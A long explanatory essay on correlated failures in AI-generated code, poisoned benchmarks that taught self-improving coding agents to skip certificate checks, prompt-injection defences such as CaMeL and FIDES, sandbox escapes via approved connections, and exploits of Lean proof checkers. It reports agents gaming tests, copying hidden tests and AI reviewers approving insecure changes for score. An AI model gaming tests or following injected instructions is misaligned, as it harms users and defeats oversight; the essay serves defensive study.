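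The main cause was a single mistake about circles. The smallest circle that contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 5. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which has a radius of 13. Such a program would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with agents from several companies. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like the geometry mistakes of 1986.

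Three-version voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. About 68 per cent of the possible trios never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program. Voting removes a mistake only when no other member of the trio shares it. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it.

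Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared ways of making versions diverse by having twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Votes among three versions from different models achieved 44 per cent of the gain that independence would have given, compared with 27 per cent when all three came from one model. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a safety engineer most needs a second version to be right. The most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, while the best model alone scored 0.98. The study left out the largest models, so newer ones may behave differently.

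### Models that agree on the wrong answer

Language models also make correlated errors outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made the same mistake more often, and so did pairs of accurate models. The link with accuracy is a problem because anyone choosing a second model will probably want an accurate one.

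A more recent experiment had models judge which of two answers was better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same errors together at 7.7 times the rate that independence predicts. The number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is roughly

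n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so these three were worth about 1.4. (The formula describes how much evidence their votes contain, not how accurate the majority is.)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding more models soon stops helping. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, any number of models would be worth at most 1.7 independent ones. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which makes 30 answers worth 1.1 independent ones.

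The same problem affects advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A committee that consults all three models therefore learns little more than it would from consulting one.

Voting can even be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting doesn't identify which model is right.

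Voting cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, though strict automatic grading may explain some of those failures. Chen also proves that how often all the models fail together cannot be determined from correlations between pairs of models, so the questions that every model gets wrong have to be counted directly.

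### Separating the code writer from the test writer

Tests can contain the same mistakes as the code, too. A model that confuses the two circles will write a test that expects a radius of 13, and the faulty program will pass it. Knight and Leveson suspected that people who build test data may likewise overlook what the programmers overlooked.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One of them, a telecoms architect, wanted separate AI systems to write the code and the tests. "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should," he said. Two others described having one model check another's work. A fourth warned that agents may cheat by hard-coding the outputs a test expects. This is harder if the agent writing the code cannot see the tests.

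The interviews show that some experienced engineers favour this separation, and why. They don't show how common that view is, because the researchers found interviewees through professional contacts and referrals and chose them for variety. They also don't show whether the practice reduces faults, because nobody measured faults. To test that, researchers could have the model that wrote a set of faulty programs write tests for half of them and a different model write tests for the other half, then compare how many faults each catches.

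Indirect evidence suggests that a different model would help. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. A fresh session of the same model can write tests from the specification without seeing the code, which stops it from copying the code's logic. But it has the same training and will probably make the same mistakes.

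### When a different vendor helps

Using several vendors works best against a fault that only one model has. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in one of three models, the other two are very unlikely to write code with the same secret trigger, so their versions will outvote the backdoored one. Comparing two compilers can expose a backdoor for a similar reason. But a vote covers only the outputs that the system compares, so it would not stop one version from leaking patient records. Poisoned public data could also reach all three vendors.

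Using models from different vendors may do little to reduce shared mistakes of the ordinary kind. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different vendors and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The vendor matters more in some other tests. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found a correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families.

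The correlation between the leading models and small open-weight ones was much lower still, at 0.07, but the small models make many more errors. On the main set of judgements, a vote among all eleven models was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set, where the leading models were much less accurate, the eleven-model vote did better. Chen also found that weaker models often outvote a strong one that is right. When he combined models of similar accuracy, they beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 percentage points.

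A weaker model may therefore be more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting on the answer. The system can use the strong model's answer when the two agree and ask a person when they don't, if there are few enough disagreements to review. This check cannot catch an error in a shared specification, such as a wrong dosing formula, because both models will implement it.

Before paying for a second model, a developer can run both on problems with trusted answers and count how often they fail together. Even 300 problems without a joint failure would show only that the joint failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. That evidence may be enough for sorting invoices, but it is far too weak for controlling an insulin pump.

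## Poisoned benchmarks: taint that enters through the tests and tools

Teams that share a faulty specification will all build the same fault into their programs, however well they are separated. Faults in shared tools and tests can spread in the same way, and people are less likely to check for them. Few programmers have read the source code of their compiler, the program that translates their code into machine code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that even reading the source code might not reveal a fault in the compiler.

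### A compiler that infects its successor

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, altered a C compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he made a second alteration, which caused the compiler to insert both alterations whenever it compiled itself. Thompson compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both alterations from the source. Anyone who then recompiled the clean source with the installed compiler got another corrupted compiler.

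This works because a compiler can retain information that its source no longer contains. Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, which C programmers write as \v. Someone first has to specify in the compiler's source that \v means character number 11. After one compilation, they can replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the installed compiler already translates \v to 11. Later versions inherit this translation, even though 11 no longer appears in the source.

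Wheeler writes on his web page *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* that Thompson actually tried the trusting trust attack on colleagues. A bug made the compiler one byte longer each time they recompiled it. The colleagues noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, possibly without ever realising what it was.

Thompson warned that any program that handles other programs could carry such an attack. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, demonstrated this with a small utility that only removes unneeded information from finished programs. They corrupted one copy of it among the ready-made tools from which the NixOS operating system builds itself. That copy infected the next one, which the system had just compiled from clean source, and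 each new copy infected its successor in the same way. The build produced a working graphical installer with a backdoor in almost every program.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for corrupted compilers from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, s is its published source code and T is a compiler from an unrelated supplier. In the simplest case, A's makers say they compiled s twice, the second time with the compiler they got from the first. The test repeats this, starting from T:

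1. s, compiled with T, gives a new compiler, B.
2. s, compiled with B, gives another compiler, C.
3. C should match A, bit for bit.

B probably won't match A, because different compilers turn the same source into different machine code. But B should behave like the compiler that produced A, since both came from s, and so it should translate s in exactly the same way. If A contains a backdoor that s does not, C will lack the backdoor and the match will fail. (If A's makers used an older version with different source code to produce A, step 1 uses that older source.)

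The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson found matter less here. Their programs had to agree on a million inputs, whereas this test has only one, s. The test is also meant to detect a deliberate alteration, which two unrelated suppliers are very unlikely to make by accident.

The test assumes that T can compile s correctly and has no backdoor that affects this job. The computer and the comparison program must also be trustworthy. B must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, but T need not be. An attacker could defeat the test by corrupting T in the same way as A, but the defender can choose T after the attack or write a new one in secret. Wheeler says that a pass is therefore "more like a legal" proof than a mathematical one, unless someone has proved that T is sound.

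In Wheeler's trials, the test exposed a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and the mismatch revealed its special treatment of a login program. Testing GCC was much harder. Wheeler could not reproduce the copy that came with Fedora Linux, because the project had not recorded exactly how it built the compiler. He built his own copy and used Intel's compiler as T, but the results still differed. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process was reusing an old library that it should have recompiled. Once he fixed this, the two compilers matched exactly. A mismatch therefore needs investigation, but it may have an innocent cause.

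A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, but the source itself may contain a backdoor. Someone still has to read it.

### Three agents and a poisoned benchmark

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) adapted Thompson's attack to AI coding agents that rewrite themselves. Such an agent consists of a fixed language model and instructions and tools that the agent can edit. It attempts a set of test problems, called a benchmark, studies its failures, and changes its instructions or tools to score better next time.

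The attacker in this study controls the benchmark, including its scoring, but not the agent or its model. They could publish a useful-looking benchmark or circulate a doctored copy of a well-known one. They want the agent to write insecure code later, on ordinary tasks unrelated to the benchmark.

The main experiment concerned a check that programs make when they connect to a website over HTTPS. The site presents a certificate to prove its identity, and a program that ignores the certificate could connect to an impostor. Only code that skipped this check could pass the poisoned tests. The clean benchmark had the same tasks, but its tests allowed safe code to pass. After each agent had revised itself for several rounds, Roesner and Kohno gave it ten new tasks, three times each. These tasks involved ordinary sites with valid certificates, so there was no reason to skip the check.

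| Agent | Model | Unsafe solutions after poisoned benchmark | Unsafe solutions after clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | not tested |
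| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |

The attack on the Darwin Gödel Machine worked only after Roesner and Kohno changed the system's instructions. The original instructions tell it to make general improvements and avoid ones that suit only particular tasks, and in early trials it never wrote the kind of tool the attack needed. They removed that guidance and encouraged it to write tools that produce reusable code, which an attacker who controlled only the benchmark could not have done. Even then, the attack worked with just one of the three models. With gpt-oss-120b, one run produced an unsafe tool, but the agent never used it.

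The other two agents needed no such help. They edited their own written instructions, sometimes to allow skipping the check only when necessary, and then skipped it every time. They did the same when the connection was a minor part of a larger job, such as downloading a user's profile picture.

Roesner and Kohno began with five kinds of vulnerability and dropped three after preliminary tests. The fourth, a hidden keyword that made a program return all its records, appeared in 12 of 30 solutions in one run of the altered Darwin Gödel Machine. It did not carry over in that agent's second run with the same model, or in single runs of the other two agents. They later had partial success with two more faults, one of which was skipping the signature check on tokens that identify users. That fault appeared in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions, depending on the agent.

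A secret backdoor was much harder to plant than a bad habit that many programmers already have. The benchmarks were also unusually concentrated, with five tasks that all encouraged the same fault. Nobody knows yet whether a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of clean ones would work.

### Clean tests did not remove it

Thompson's backdoor survived recompilation from clean source. Roesner and Kohno tested whether their contamination would also last by taking one contaminated version of each agent and letting it continue improving on other benchmarks. After more rounds on the clean benchmark, the altered Darwin Gödel Machine still wrote unsafe code in 28 of 30 attempts, and the other two agents did so in all 30. A general security benchmark, to which they had added a task about certificates, hardly helped, with unsafe code in 27, 30 and 30 attempts respectively.

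The clean benchmark failed because code that skips the certificate check still works on a site with a valid certificate. The agent gets full marks either way, so it has no reason to delete the bad instruction. The security benchmark did penalise skipping the check, but its certificate task was worded so differently that it often didn't trigger that behaviour.

A third benchmark, which closely matched the poisoned tasks but penalised the fault, reduced the number of unsafe solutions to 8, 0 and 0 out of 30. Only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction completely. The Self-Improving Coding Agent kept a milder version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a safe tool but kept the unsafe one too. Designing the benchmark also required knowing what the poison was.

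### How well the defences worked

Using a stronger model was not a reliable defence. Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models of late 2025, resisted the attack in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine but not in the other two agents. Newer models may do better, but a model better at finding ways to pass tests might also be easier to mislead with bad tests.

Mentioning security in the task gave mixed results. When the new tasks had names such as "authenticate user", every agent checked the token signatures properly. But Hyperagents still skipped the certificate check in a task called "secure fetch".

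The Self-Improving Coding Agent already used three AI reviewers to examine each change to the agent. In the Qwen runs, all three endorsed skipping the check everywhere because skipping it raised the score. In the Sonnet run, the agent called the practice a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the bad instruction stayed.

Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, told to veto anything insecure. It approved the first change, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half of the agent's solutions to the new tasks were unsafe. In the next round it insisted on restoring the check, and all the solutions were safe. This is encouraging, but it is only one short experiment. A reviewer that never sees the benchmark score would have less reason to approve an insecure change.

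Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary code-scanning tools to catch this fault easily, though they did not test any. It is easier to detect than Thompson's backdoor, which existed only in machine code, because these agents stored the poison in instructions and tools that anyone could read.

### What else crosses the wall

The monitor in a clean room reads the specification, but the clean team may also receive tests, as Gary Davidian did from NEC. Tests are also requirements, so the monitor should read them as carefully as the specification. If a test for an insulin pump expects too large a dose, a program with the right formula will fail it, and the clean team may well change the formula until the program passes.

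Review instructions need the same care, because they determine what the reviewers look for. The original committee objected to complexity and poor testing, and none of the three agents' instructions mentioned security.

Tests can also leak information that isolation is meant to keep out. While setting up Hyperagents, Roesner and Kohno found that the project's version history still contained the hidden tests and reference answers, and that Sonnet 4.5 had copied from them. They closed this leak in both Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine before the main experiments.

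A project can record where each test, tool and review instruction came from, who approved it and when the agent used it. The record has to cover old versions too. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds malicious code to version 2 of a compiler's source and removes it from version 3. Version 2 infects version 3, and an auditor who reads only versions 1 and 3 finds nothing. Similarly, an auditor who checks only the current benchmark would miss a poisoned one that a developer used earlier and has since replaced.

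Such records show where to look, but not whether a test is sound. In 2015, attackers persuaded iPhone developers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools, and Wheeler cites an estimate that this put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps. Comparing the copy with Apple's original would have exposed the counterfeit, but this check can't expose a benchmark whose original was poisoned. To detect that, a developer needs a second set of tests, written by someone else, that the agent never uses to improve itself.

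### Rebuilding an agent

Diverse double-compiling doesn't carry over directly to a coding agent. An agent given the same task twice may write two different programs, both correct, so a mismatch isn't evidence of tampering. A developer could instead save every response from the model and replay them, which should reproduce the final agent exactly. This would reveal whether anyone had tampered with the agent afterwards. But the replay would also reproduce the effects of a poisoned benchmark, because the benchmark is part of the agent's source.

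An independent rebuild would therefore have to start from a clean copy of the original agent and use a different model, with separately written tests and review instructions. The two finished agents would have very different code, so the developer would compare how their programs behave. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) similarly proposes having several independent models write the code and looking for discrepancies, since nobody can reliably find hidden behaviour by inspecting a model's parameters. Like any vote among models, this fails if the same poison has reached all of them.

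The comparison also has to include inputs that would expose a difference. Two programs that fetch web pages will return identical results from a thousand sites with valid certificates, even if only one program checks them. The results differ only when a site presents an invalid certificate, so someone has to think to test that case.

Rare faults also take many trials to find. A fault that appears in 30 of 30 solutions is obvious at once, but a fault that appears in only 2 per cent of solutions would take about 150 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

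A developer can at least confine the randomness to the writing stage. The developer can freeze the source code an agent produces, have people review it and compile it with a deterministic compiler that has passed Wheeler's test. The machine code would then correspond to the source the reviewers read, even if no agent could reproduce that source.

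## CaMeL: keeping an agent's plan away from untrusted text

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a bug report. Unlike poisoning a benchmark, it doesn't require the attacker to wait for the agent to rewrite itself. The model receives its user's request and the outside text as one stream of words, so it may follow the hidden instructions as if the user had written them.

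Filters and extra training make the attack less likely to work, but they don't rule it out. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) recounts how attackers who adapted to twelve such defences beat most of them over 90 per cent of the time. Most of the twelve had originally been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, works more like a clean room, because the model that decides what to do never reads the untrusted text.

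### Planning before reading

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the design builds on his 2023 proposal, which gave one model the tools and had another read untrusted text. In CaMeL, a planner model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the emails, notes and web pages. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything, and it can only return a value of the type the program specifies, such as an email address. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from and checks a set of policies before each action.

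In Willison's main example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner's program would have roughly five steps:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name from them.
3. Have it extract Bob's email address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
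5. Send the document to that address.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the agent to email him every contract on the drive. An ordinary agent might do it. CaMeL writes its program before reading the notes, so nothing in them can add a step to it.

The attacker could instead write in the notes that Bob has a new address. The quarantined model may then return the attacker's address, and Willison's 2023 design would send the document there. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes, which other people can edit. If the policy allows sending only to trusted recipients, the interpreter holds the email until the user approves it.

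The document's name also came from the notes, so the attacker could change the name and have the payroll file sent to the real Bob. A policy can prevent this by checking whether Bob may read the file. But if Bob may read both this year's price list and last year's, that policy won't stop the agent from sending him the wrong one.

### Typed values as the specification channel

In clean-room terms, the quarantined model is the exposed side, the planner is the clean side, and the typed values are the specification channel. The interpreter acts as the monitor and keeps the record. The separation is stricter than at Phoenix, where the clean engineers had to read the specification before writing anything. CaMeL's planner writes the program first, and the interpreter then puts in the values without showing them to the planner. Unlike the witnesses against Oliver North, the planner therefore has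 no exposure to disregard.

The interpreter is also a more limited monitor than a person. It can check that a value is an email address and that it came from the notes, but not that the address is Bob's.

An attacker can do less with a narrower type. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system from Microsoft that ranks types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice among eight known contacts carries three bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A FIDES policy can let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence an important action while barring free text. One bit is too small to hold an instruction, but if the question is whether a manager has approved a payment, an attacker can still get the payment approved by making the answer "yes".

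### Information-flow labels

CaMeL and FIDES both attach labels to data. An integrity label records whether a value came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When an agent combines several values, the result is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people allowed to read all of them may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker in it. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but may not see them yet. A reply written after reading both emails has the readers

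{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own.

The labels describe where data came from, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In Microsoft's work with GitHub, files from private repositories get the label "trusted". If a company's AI model wrote a faulty dosing formula and someone saved it in a private repository, the formula would get that label too.

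Costa and colleagues also assume that the language models themselves, including the planner, are trustworthy. If the planner had a backdoor and wrote an attacker's address directly into its program, the address would look like part of the user's plan. CaMeL and FIDES therefore offer much less protection from an untrusted model than from untrusted text, although a policy that limits who may receive a file could still help.

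### A wrong address is still an address

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that only the planner decides which actions can happen, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that an attacker cannot corrupt the values those actions use. Separating the two models guarantees control-flow integrity but not data-flow security. Policies can provide some data-flow security when an action has a clear meaning, such as "send this file to this person".

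Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. An action for these agents is just a click at certain coordinates, which makes it hard to write a policy for. The planner has to prepare for whatever might appear, for example by including a step that closes any cookie notice. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reported its position, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site, taking only actions that were in the plan. They tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but their attacks got past both defences.

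Information can also leak through side channels. Someone who can observe what an agent does, or whether it stops, may infer something about data they are not allowed to read. CaMeL's developers demonstrated such leaks in CaMeL itself. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound. They built an alternative and checked its security theorems with the proof checker Lean. On a set of banking tasks, the alternative resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Even with a sound tracking system, someone still has to choose the right policies.

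### How many tasks survive

The standard test is AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated email, banking and similar applications, and 629 cases in which an attacker interferes. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. For an agent that can move money, the added security seems worth the drop of seven percentage points in completed tasks.

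How many tasks CaMeL can complete depends on its policies, however. Garby and colleagues found that turning on its policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Leaving the checks off would restore those tasks but would be unsafe. Costa and colleagues found that without policy checks, every design they tested allowed practical attacks, including their own, FIDES. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo.

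AgentDojo also suits CaMeL unusually well. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six of its 97 tasks that require an agent to change its plan after reading something, and introduces 60 new tasks that all do. For instance, a checkout page may contain an instruction to log in first, which the agent must follow to finish the purchase. An unprotected agent using GPT-4o completed 53 per cent of the new tasks when not under attack, and 38 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. With each of the four models in the main comparison, CaMeL completed no tasks and no attacks succeeded, which is the same score an agent would get by doing nothing.

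That is a limit of planning before reading, but a test made up only of such tasks doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary work. A planner may also be able to handle some of them. Foerster and colleagues had their planner write out many possible situations in advance, which made the average program about 213 lines long, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. They tried it on 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The protected agent completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 when allowed five attempts. The second figure somewhat overstates how well it would do in practice, because someone would have to work out which of the five attempts had succeeded.

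The attacks in all these tests mostly did not target the defence being tested. This matters less for the order of actions than it did for filters, because a cleverer hidden instruction still cannot add a step to a finished program, but it matters more for values and policies. Narisetty and colleagues tried a tailored attack on Progent, a system that checks an ordinary agent's actions against rules. Progent had cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the tailored attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but they used one handmade attack on a small, weak model, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45 to 27 per cent.

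### Partial adoption, policies and approvals

Some products have adopted parts of these designs. In Google's Chrome browser, the agent's main planning model still reads web pages, so it is exposed to untrusted text. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, partly inspired by CaMeL, that can veto the planner's proposed actions. It sees only a description of each action, which keeps it isolated from the untrusted text.

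Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model by default. But if a developer forgets to label a tool, the system treats its output as trusted and public. A clean room with the same rule would count an engineer as unexposed if nobody had asked her whether she had seen the original material. Microsoft has invited comments on whether to reverse the default for unlabeled tools.

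Someone also has to write the policies. To add a new set of tools to Microsoft's labelling gateway, a developer must describe each tool's output, write a function that passes labels through it, and write or choose a policy. An agent with 33 tools, the average in Li and colleagues' tasks, would need about a hundred descriptions, functions and policies in total, and the developer would have to update them whenever the tools changed.

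When a policy blocks something useful, the usual answer is to ask the user for permission, which works badly if it happens often. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 per cent of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. A policy that stops the email to Bob's supposed new address achieves little if the user approves it without reading the address.

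### What a sandbox leaves unprotected

Anthropic cut permission requests by 84 per cent by running Claude Code in an execution sandbox. A sandbox limits which files a program can open, which computers it can contact and what else it can do to the machine. These limits apply regardless of why the program takes an action, so they also work against mistakes and against a model with bad intentions, which is where CaMeL is weakest.

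In an internal test in February 2026, for example, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated trials. CaMeL's planner would have treated those instructions as the user's own request. A sandbox that blocked the server or kept the credentials out of reach would have stopped the theft.

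But a sandbox can't distinguish good and bad uses of a connection it permits. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went through because the destination was on the approved list. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. Anthropic now checks the source of a request as well as its destination, rejecting requests from inside the virtual machine unless they carry that machine's own session token.

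Developers can combine the two approaches. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that splits a job into stages with different permissions. The stage that reads untrusted text has no network access, and the stage with network access receives that text only through an explicit connection. This separation adds only about five milliseconds each time a program starts. Deciding what may pass through the connection is still as hard as it is in any other clean room.

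Neither approach checks the agent's work. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks that only make a summary misleading. An agent in a perfect sandbox can still write an insulin pump controller with the wrong dosing formula, and the fault does harm only after the file leaves the sandbox. (Lean's Comparator, a tool for checking proofs, also uses a sandbox, but it checks the proof as well.) In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) therefore treat an agent's code as untrusted even when it was written inside their container, and they want a person to review it. They cite a study of more than 33,000 code changes submitted by agents, which found that proper review was taking more human effort, especially when it included thorough security checks.

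## Lean's Comparator and aviation's tool rules: checking the artifact instead of its origin

People struggle to review everything that agents write, but a small program can check one kind of output, mathematical proofs. The result is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or an attacker.

### Proofs about every input

Lean is a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. Its proof checker, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of Lean's logic. These theorems can be about software. Suppose an insulin pump's program calculates a dose of x units and then delivers min(x, 10), the smaller of x and 10. The theorem "for every input, the pump delivers at most 10 units" has a very short proof, because the smaller of two numbers cannot exceed either of them.

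Now suppose a model adds a backdoor that delivers 50 units when the pump receives one particular 64-bit number. Random tests would miss it, but the proof has to cover every 64-bit number. For that one, it would have to show that 50 is at most 10, so no valid proof exists, and the engineer does not need to find or even suspect the backdoor.

*Prediction* (2025), an essay on the future of software verification, argues that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing proofs, because the checker will reject the nonsense and the model can try again. The essay says that sneaking an invalid proof past such a small checker is "virtually impossible". Lean's developers are more cautious. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the user or exploit bugs. It puts all unreviewed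 AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

The main reason for this caution is that a Lean file can change how Lean reads it. A file can redefine the symbol ≤, for example, or run its own code on the computer that compiles it. The kernel might then correctly approve a theorem that differs from the one the file appears to state.

### How Comparator judges a proof

Comparator is a tool for judging proofs from people or models that nobody trusts. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built it for competitions in which AI models solve maths problems. The manual and Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describe roughly these steps:

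1. Someone trusted writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves a blank where the proof should go. The model submits a solution file containing the same theorem with a proof.
2. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox.
3. A separate program exports the compiled theorem and proof as plain data. After this step, nothing the model wrote can run as code.
4. Comparator checks that the theorem matches the challenge exactly, along with every definition the theorem depends on.
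5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Normally there are three.
6. It replays the exported proof in Lean's kernel. In "paranoid" mode, several separately written kernels must all accept it.

Step 4 stops a model from redefining the pump's maximum dose as 1,000 units and then proving that the pump never exceeds it. Step 5 stops the model from declaring the theorem as an axiom.

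With Comparator, the model may have read anything, including the challenge and every earlier attempt, whereas Phoenix needed engineers who had never read IBM's code. The exported file is still a narrow channel like the one in a clean room, but it carries the finished work instead of a specification.

Comparator is less reliable when the challenge leaves a definition blank as well as a proof. In the documentation's example, the solver is supposed to fill in "true" or "false" and then prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A solver can instead fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The kernel will accept that proof, so someone has to read the answer.

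A favourable verdict depends on a trusted base that includes:

- the consistency of Lean's logic
- Comparator's own code, including the export
- the sandbox, and the operating system and hardware under it
- at least one kernel that correctly rejects any given bad proof
- a challenge file that means what its readers think it means
- a clean start, since compiling the solution earlier without protection could have let it alter the challenge.

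Software engineers can examine most of this once and reuse it for thousands of proofs. But the challenge file is new each time, and whoever checks the one for an insulin pump controller has to understand insulin.

### Errors in the checkers

In January 2026, Hanson posted a file of about 20 lines that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*). The file bypassed the normal route to pass the kernel a malformed object, and the kernel then accepted contradictory statements about that object. The checking tools lean4checker and SafeVerify also accepted the file. Comparator rejected it because exporting the malformed object as text turned it into an ordinary number, which removed the contradiction. SafeVerify's developer posted a fix within six hours.

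A more serious case followed in July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the "disproof", as did a recent version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language.

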